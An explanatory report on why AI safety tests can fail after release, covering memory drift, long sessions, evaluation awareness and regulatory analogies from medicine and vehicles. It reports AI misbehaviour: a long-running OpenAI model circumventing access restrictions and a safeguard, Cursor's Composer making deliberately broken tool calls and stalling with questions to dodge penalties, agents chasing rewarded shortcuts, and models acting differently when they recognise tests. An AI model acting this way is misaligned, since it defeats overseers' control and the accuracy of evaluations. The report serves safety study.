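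Some of the errors came from summaries. In one example, an agent had processed two emails offering severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. It summarised these in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which was in neither email.

Other experiments show that a memory's content matters as well as its length. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports degraded tool use at rates of 0.38–0.83 when agents were given biased memories and 0.05–0.12 when they were given neutral ones. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme. For instance, a record of money worries could make a request for help with a financial crime seem more justified.

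Unrelated material may still affect an agent's behaviour. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which agents keep notes in ordinary files. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work increased the rate at which agents exposed passwords and similar credentials in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw. The difference is only four of the 20 test tasks, but it suggests that a model's results on one platform may not hold on another.

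Refusals can weaken as well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests it completed successfully rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the lost refusals did not lead to working harmful code. Some of the change may come from having any coding text in context, because the agent had no memory in the first test.

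Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past records favoured a shortcut. A customer service agent might see that refunds had received good ratings and start offering them to people who had not asked. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the business.

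Accumulated text can change the positions a model states. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts from the opposing side. When GPT-5 gathered its own material from the web, only 1.7% of its positions changed. The debates used questions on which models often disagree, and positions on those are probably easier to shift than most. The text stayed in one context window, so the study did not test whether a memory system would carry the new positions into later sessions.

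### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the best-documented case of a long-running agent. The agent is an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

OpenAI began with limited, monitored use inside the company, where staff saw behaviour that existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, its instructions were to post results only to the company's internal Slack. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then posted its results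 publicly. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a safeguard that had blocked its first attempt, telling the user that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at this.
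- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, and can pause the session and alert the user. Its existing controls had mostly judged one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to something that nobody would have approved.
- It made it easier for users to inspect a long session and see what the agent had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

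OpenAI does not report the number of sessions or incidents, how long the pause lasted, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught, or how often it interrupted harmless work. The replays were also imperfect, because the model might not have misbehaved again even without new safeguards. "Low severity" also depends on what one counts. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. The account is good evidence that these failures happened, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them, but it is weaker evidence of how well the remedies work.

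Longer runs create risk in two ways. The first is that they contain more opportunities. If an agent takes an unwanted action with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one in n steps is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in a run of 100 steps and 63% in a run of 10,000. The chance per step may also rise during the run, as the agent loses track of its instructions. A short test can give a reasonable estimate of the chance per step at the start but cannot detect a later rise.

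*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes a similar criticism of the risk reports that AI companies publish. Redwood argues that these reports should not assume that a model will keep the motivations it has at the start of deployment. Copies of a model that share files or other context could pass bad tendencies to one another. Redwood thinks current models are still quite unlikely to become consistently hostile in this way, because they are not reliable or stealthy enough, but it expects the risk to grow.

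### Why tests expire when a model learns

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that safety evaluations would expire if models learned continually from their users. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

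After six months, the test results may be wrong about both CodeBot's capabilities and its refusals. It may have learned how to exploit vulnerabilities from security researchers who discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. It may also refuse less often, even if nobody has attacked it. Users sometimes object to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will learn that people who object are usually legitimate, and it will give way more often.

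What a model learns in safety training is stored in the same weights as its other skills, so new learning can overwrite its refusals. Testing more often would help, but if the test conversations also became training data, CodeBot might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but Shao and colleagues found a comparable effect in real models. They examined models that had trained themselves on coding tasks they generated, and all of them became less safe. They checked two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, and the share of safe answers to harmful requests tended to fall. The result shows that a model can come to refuse fewer harmful requests even when it is trained only to get better at programming. It is weak evidence of how quickly CodeBot would change, because these models were small and did not learn from users.

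At least one widely used product now updates its weights from live use. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor trains it on the suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new models frequently throughout the day. Together, Cursor Tab and the company's Composer model come close to CodeBot, except that their weights change in batches rather than during each conversation.

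Composer has already learned some unwanted habits from its users' responses. Jackson and colleagues report that it began to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples and never penalised them. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward.

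Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, which answers much of the Initiative's objection, but small declines could still add up. At its fastest pace of one release every five hours, Composer would have about 34 releases a week. If each version refused harmful requests 0.2 percentage points less often than the one before, most tests would not detect the difference, yet the refusal rate would fall by almost 7 points in a week. To detect the total decline, a developer would have to compare new versions with the one it originally evaluated, not just with the previous release. The Initiative's proposed limits on drift are based on this idea.

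Cursor is still an exception, although S&P Global (2026) describes a common perception that generative AI systems learn on the job. Better memory may reduce the demand for weight updates like Cursor's. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that written notes will become a useful form of learning over 2026 and 2027 without any change to the weights.

### What can be undone

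Memory is the easiest of the three to correct if someone can find the faulty entry, because the system stops using an entry once it is deleted. But *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can gradually make stored information less accurate, and deleting the original record does not correct the summaries made from it. In the severance example, deleting both emails would leave the invented pay range in place. Clearing the whole memory store would remove the range, but also everything useful. Replacing the model may not help either, because operators often keep or migrate its memory when they upgrade the model, as *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out.

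A user can end a long session at any time, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, also found the submission during an evaluation and built on it. This leak of a training technique did little harm, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the agent had published customer records.

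A learned change to the weights is the hardest to isolate, and restoring an earlier version also discards anything useful the model has learned since. Developers can limit this loss with low-rank adaptation, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes as adding a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model. An operator can remove the added weights to recover the original model, but cannot easily isolate one lesson within them. The operator also has to know which version to restore. This is harder than with a bug introduced on a specific date, because CodeBot's refusals would weaken over thousands of interactions, not in a single update.

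## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

A test shows how a system behaved under the test's conditions. Anyone who relies on the result after release assumes that conditions in use will be similar, or that the differences do not matter. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot, each in a new conversation without stored memories, and the chatbot refuses them all. This is good evidence about its first replies to such requests, but much weaker evidence about how the same model will behave in a companion app with months of personal notes, two hundred turns into a conversation.

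*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transport assumption. The paper analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent at each stage in turn and record whether it succeeds. The researchers use these records to calculate an upper limit on the risk after release. The limit holds only if the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened earlier. The tests do not check this, and the experiments on long conversations and stored memory give good reasons to doubt it.

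### How small risks add up

If the chance of failure is the same at every turn, the formula for an agent's steps, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also works for the turns of a conversation. A more general version lets the chance vary:

**P(at least one failure in n turns) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

Here p₁ is the chance of failure at the first turn, p₂ the chance at the second, and so on. If the chance stays at 0.1% per turn, a 200-turn conversation has about an 18% chance of containing at least one failure. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.001 percentage points each turn, it reaches only 0.3% by turn 200, but the chance of at least one failure in the conversation is about 33%.

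| Length of conversation | Constant 0.1% per turn | Rising from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 turns | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 turns | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 100 turns | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 200 turns | 18.1% | 32.9% |

The two systems are almost identical over ten turns, so a test of that length could not realistically tell them apart.

These figures assume that turns are independent, but failures tend to cluster, because a bad reply stays in the context and a user may keep returning to the same subject. In the most extreme case, one conversation in 1,000 would go wrong at every turn and the other 999 never would. The failure rate at each turn would still be 0.1%, but only 0.1% of conversations would contain a failure, compared with 18% if turns were independent. Both cases produce an average of 200 bad replies per 1,000 conversations, but in the extreme case one person receives all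 of them, rather than about 180 people receiving one or two each, which could be far more dangerous if that person is in distress.

When harm requires several successes, the risk is higher if those successes depend on each other. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of two stages, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. An example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues implies that the chance is 10% if one hidden circumstance decides both outcomes.

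Evaluators can avoid the assumption by measuring how often a system fails at each turn among conversations that have been safe until then. The formula is exact when p₁, p₂ and so on are these rates. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people who intend to treat themselves, calculates such rates for the second and third turns.

### What a perfect test record supports

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. By the rule of three, if a system passes all n independent tests, its failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests, which is about 5% when p is 3/n.

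Passing 1,000 short tests without a failure suggests that a system's failure rate in short tests is below about 0.3%. Those tests don't measure how often it fails at turn 200. Even if the rate stayed at 0.3% per turn, the chance of at least one failure over 200 turns would be about 45%.

To bring that chance below 1%, a developer would need about 60,000 one-turn tests without a failure, and would have to assume that turns are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. About 300 complete conversations of 200 turns without a failure would support the same limit. They also contain 60,000 turns, but they require neither assumption, only that the test conversations resemble the ones customers will have.

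The same test record can support a much weaker claim about an agent if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed all ten attempts at each stage of a four-stage task. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this limit for up to 169 attempts in use. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the limit for only 10 attempts. A company that lets an agent save its work between attempts therefore needs much more evidence, even though the model is the same.

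### One success and dependable success

Many benchmarks give a model one try at each question, which hides how often it would fail on another try. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of answers even at the setting that minimises randomness. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with few samples per prompt, and the estimate stabilised only after a moderate number of repetitions. Small differences in this rate matter for popular products. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 daily failures, and a rate of 0.01% means about 100. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ this much.

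*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on this consistency measure.

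The results also show how misleading it can be to assume that a system's answers are independent. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its 16 answers to a group had been independent, it would have got all of them right only 49% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions.

Lowering reasoning effort, which companies sometimes do to shorten waiting times, reduced consistency more than accuracy. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try score fell by less than five points, to 90.9%, but its consistency score fell by more than 17 points, to 63.1%. A company that checked only the single-try score could easily underestimate the effect of the change.

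These percentages do not apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The test also used single questions without tools, so it did not measure safety or performance in long conversations.

### Tests with simulated users

Single-response tests are poorly suited to harm that builds up gradually. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the conversations could still change the student's decisions and create emotional dependence. Standard tests also tend to treat all users as alike, and they examine the text without measuring its effect, so a classifier can detect manipulative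 language but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

Ibrahim and colleagues call for interactive evaluations, which follow an exchange over many turns and examine its effect on the user. The cheapest kind uses a model to play the user. Simulation also lets researchers study situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as a teenager's growing attachment to a chatbot.

However, simulated users are often too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same customer service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People left out information and complained when something went wrong, whereas simulators tended to volunteer every detail and stay polite. The agent succeeded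 less often with a few models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but probably because those models were bad at following the task.

Real users also write much less than simulated ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. Better instructions may not make simulated users realistic. *AutoSim* (2026) tried several sets of instructions on a simulated search user, and a classifier could still easily distinguish its sessions from real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This would also be sensible for safety tests, although these studies did not measure how much simulators distort the results of such tests.

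### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has customers can test a new model on their past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so the researchers can see whether the test correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

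The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, replay was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

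Its worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. If the two environments had been identical, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. An accurate forecast therefore required reproducing the software around the model, as well as using the right model and realistic conversations.

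For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate also changed more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the causes, because OpenAI updated system prompts and other settings during these periods. Whatever the cause, a forecast made at release can become outdated.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, giving it access to a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool responses. An AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

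Replay can start from turn 199 of a real conversation, but it checks only the next reply, so it does not show how the user would have reacted to the new model over the following fifty turns. Outside researchers also lack recent private conversations to replay. When the OpenAI team used an older public collection instead, the average forecast error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### Studies over time and results by turn

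Researchers have to study people to find out whether a system changes them. In a controlled study, they can randomly assign participants to different versions of a chatbot and measure their mood, beliefs and behaviour over weeks or months. This can establish cause and effect, which chat logs alone usually cannot. But such studies are expensive, and researchers must protect participants from the harm they are studying. Companies also replace models so often that a model may be off the market before a six-month study of it ends.

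Ibrahim and colleagues point to a cheaper approach, in which researchers analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and repeatedly surveyed some of the users. They also suggest that once a study has linked a behaviour to harm, developers can check for it with ordinary automated tests.

Developers could make better use of all these methods by reporting results for each turn or period of use. In the earlier example, the failure rate triples from the first turn to the last, but this can't be seen from the 200-turn average of 0.2%. Salmani and Lewis suggest also reporting the time to the first unsafe reply and whether the system recovers afterwards. Reports should include the number of conversations that reached each length, because few people may reach turn 200, and those who do may differ from those who left at turn 5.

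### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test or real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests in every group and misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It recognised replayed conversations much less often, labelling them as tests at no more than 2.6 times the rate for real traffic.

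The ability to tell tests from real use is widespread and seems to be improving. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it did not. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the most obviously dangerous episodes may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added thoughts about being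 tested to models' reasoning or removed them. In some experiments, this changed how often models took covert actions, while in others it had little effect on their answers.

Doubt about whether a model would behave the same way in use can be enough to make a test result unusable. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

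### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power connect test results to conditions of use through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A safety case for the homework helper could look like this:

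- The claim is that the helper is acceptably safe for pupils aged 12 to 16 in a supervised classroom, with a named model version, the tutor prompt, no memory and at most 30 turns per session.
- The argument is that the software enforces these settings and that the tests used the same ones, with questions typical of these pupils.
- The evidence consists of failure rates for each of the 30 turns, the results of a classroom trial, and proof that sessions really do end at turn 30.

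If the company later removes the 30-turn limit, its test results will still be accurate, but they will no longer support the claim. The company will have to test longer sessions or restore the limit. If the claim doesn't state its context, staff could easily keep citing the old results.

Safety cases are harder to maintain for AI than for aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that a supplier may update a model without telling the company that uses it. They propose revising the case whenever new test or monitoring results arrive, having an independent body check it, and keeping every approved version in a registry.

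### Cost and unforeseen conditions

Even when the conditions are known, testing every combination takes many conversations. The earlier example of five system prompts, four kinds of memory and four sets of tools gives 80 combinations, even if every conversation has the same length. Just to show that each combination fails in less than 1% of conversations, a developer would need 300 conversations of 200 turns for each, or 24,000 conversations and 4.8 million turns in total. Most developers will have to concentrate on the most common or most dangerous combinations, or restrict the product to fewer of them.

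Even a very large test can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations in the sample, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for it.

That does not help with conditions nobody has thought of. A new tool may lead people to use a system in ways that don't appear in any past conversation, and a safety case cannot name a condition its writers have not imagined. OpenAI's practice of turning incidents into new tests covers such a condition only after it has caused a problem.

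## How do medicine and transport regulate products that are safe only under set conditions?

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and vehicles often allow a product only for certain users, places or amounts, so they can judge it within those limits without evidence about every possible use. An operating envelope is the declared range of conditions within which someone has shown a system to be acceptably safe. Device makers, car makers and drug regulators each set and enforce these limits differently, and each approach fits a general-purpose chatbot only in part.

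### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to apply again to make a significant change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this process suits AI devices badly because their manufacturers expect to keep updating them.

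FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a change plan, formally a predetermined change control plan, along with its application for the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may make the listed changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes planned in advance. The current US guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

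- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also states how often updates will occur, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
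- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA gives the example of imaginary software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. It may release the new version if false alarms fall significantly and the software still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original device did:

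**S(new) ≥ S(original) − z**

S is sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, and z is the largest loss the plan allows. If the original detects 95% of these patients and z is two percentage points, the new version must detect at least 93%, and the manufacturer needs enough test data to rule out a lower figure.

Suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot claim this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer has to submit a new application, even though the device has improved.

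Always comparing each version with the original, as with the device, would also suit frequently updated products such as Cursor's Composer, where small declines could add up unnoticed.

A change of user can also require a new application. In another of FDA's examples, software helps healthcare providers assess skin lesions from photographs. The manufacturer's plan allows it to add smartphones whose cameras meet certain specifications, but not to release a version for patients. The software would analyse lesions much as before, but the plan did not consider the risks of patients using it alone. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA can seek to have the device seized or its sale stopped.

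Few manufacturers use change plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Researchers found all the recommended elements in 72% of these plans. They did not establish why so few manufacturers had applied for one.

Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that even a permitted update can make that experience out of date. Notices about every small change would overload doctors, so the paper proposes telling users only about changes above a set threshold of importance.

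### FDA and chatbots for mental health

According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, but the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. It has asked for advice on how to regulate such devices.

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with major depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members thought a prescription version could give more people access to help. They also worried about drift, overuse and missed signs of danger, and wanted the manufacturer to monitor for these problems after release. They considered the chatbot much riskier if it were available without a prescription, and riskier still if it also diagnosed people. For children and adolescents,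 they wanted strict limits on use and continuous oversight by a clinician.

Speakers disagreed about when to deal with drift. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted FDA to examine it before authorising a device, because he thought the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought models change so quickly that developers should test them continually, with FDA auditing the process.

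In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive over many turns. The risk could therefore increase within a single conversation.

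FDA's discussion paper also proposes ten areas for testing. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, reports that one area covers whether the device drifts outside its purpose over many turns, and another covers reliability in long conversations. The manufacturer would test the finished device with its actual settings, not just the underlying model. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

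None of these proposals is binding. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

### A change plan for a chatbot

A change plan would suit many of a chatbot company's deliberate changes. The company could list planned updates to the model, system prompt or memory feature and set a pass mark for each. If OpenAI had thought to include a limit on sycophancy in such a plan, it would have had a clear reason to hold back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

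Setting pass marks is harder for a product without a stated purpose. The patient monitor has to detect instability, so its manufacturer knows what to measure. A general-purpose chatbot might help people with both tax returns and bereavement.

FDA's authority also depends on a product's intended use. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the agency does not review. At the November meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research (NCHR) objected that vulnerable users may go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A conversation could therefore become medical without any change to the product or its marketing.

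A more basic limitation is that change plans apply only when the manufacturer changes something. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, but that a generative device's performance may drift without any design change. A change plan would cover a new version of a companion app, but not a change in the existing version's behaviour two hundred turns into a conversation.

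### Operating limits for automated vehicles

A car that drives itself well on a dry motorway may fail in fog, even though its software has not changed. Manufacturers therefore declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines the term and divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At the FDA's November meeting, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily proposed a similar scale for generative AI in health care.

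Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which California approved in 2023, could operate only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain, heavy fog or construction zones. It is a Level 3 system, so the car drives itself within these limits but a person must take over when asked.

Rules can also specify what a car must do when it goes beyond its operating limits. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to prompt the driver to take over. If the car is approaching a known limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must do this early enough that it can still stop before reaching the limit. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds, then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without relying on a person.

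A declared limit on use has little effect if the software does not enforce it. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot struck a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise constantly. Tesla had designed it for roads without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US, attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. Tesla had argued that operating limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it.

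In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars and added warnings and controls through a software update. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Pulling over to stop can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a collision, but the taxi had not detected that she was underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

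### Operating limits for a chatbot

The Tesla case is relevant to chatbots because terms of use that exclude children or forbid medical use resemble a car manual that tells drivers to stay on certain roads. Software that disables a feature for children is a much stronger limit, although its effect depends on how well the company can identify them.

It is harder for a chatbot than for a car to detect when it is outside its limits. A car can compare its location with a map and use sensors to detect rain, but a chatbot has to infer most of its circumstances from text, and a user can switch the topic from homework to self-harm in one message. A classifier can look for such changes, but it will sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm.

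It is also unclear what the chatbot should do next. Ending the session is the closest equivalent to stopping the car, but could leave a suicidal user without help. Sending everyone to emergency care would also be a poor solution. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA's discussion paper treats both too little and too much escalation as potential safety problems. Drive Pilot can hand control to a person in the driver's seat, but a companion app may have nobody to take over when its user is alone at home. A company that wanted a safe handover would have to arrange and staff one.

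### Conditions attached to medicines

An operational design domain mainly describes a vehicle's surroundings, whereas the risk of a medicine depends more on the patient and the dose. Under a 2007 law, FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks only with extra precautions. A REMS can require special training for doctors, restrict where patients receive the medicine, or require a test before each new supply.

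Esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other treatments, can cause sedation and a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. Patients may therefore use it only at a certified clinic, where staff observe them for at least two hours after each dose.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other medicines have failed, but it can cause a dangerous fall in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. The standard schedule is a blood test every week for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that. For most patients, doctors interrupt treatment if the neutrophil count falls below 1,000 cells per microlitre.

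For years, a REMS tied the supply of clozapine to the reporting of these tests. FDA ended the programme in June 2025 because it no longer considered the programme necessary and expected its removal to improve access. The agency still recommends the tests. Strict conditions can keep a useful treatment from people who need it, so regulators have to review those conditions as evidence accumulates.

The FDA is already trying comparable conditions on an AI therapy service. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected manufacturers can offer devices the agency has not yet authorised, including devices for depression and anxiety. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, and manufacturers collect data on safety and results. Patients must give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

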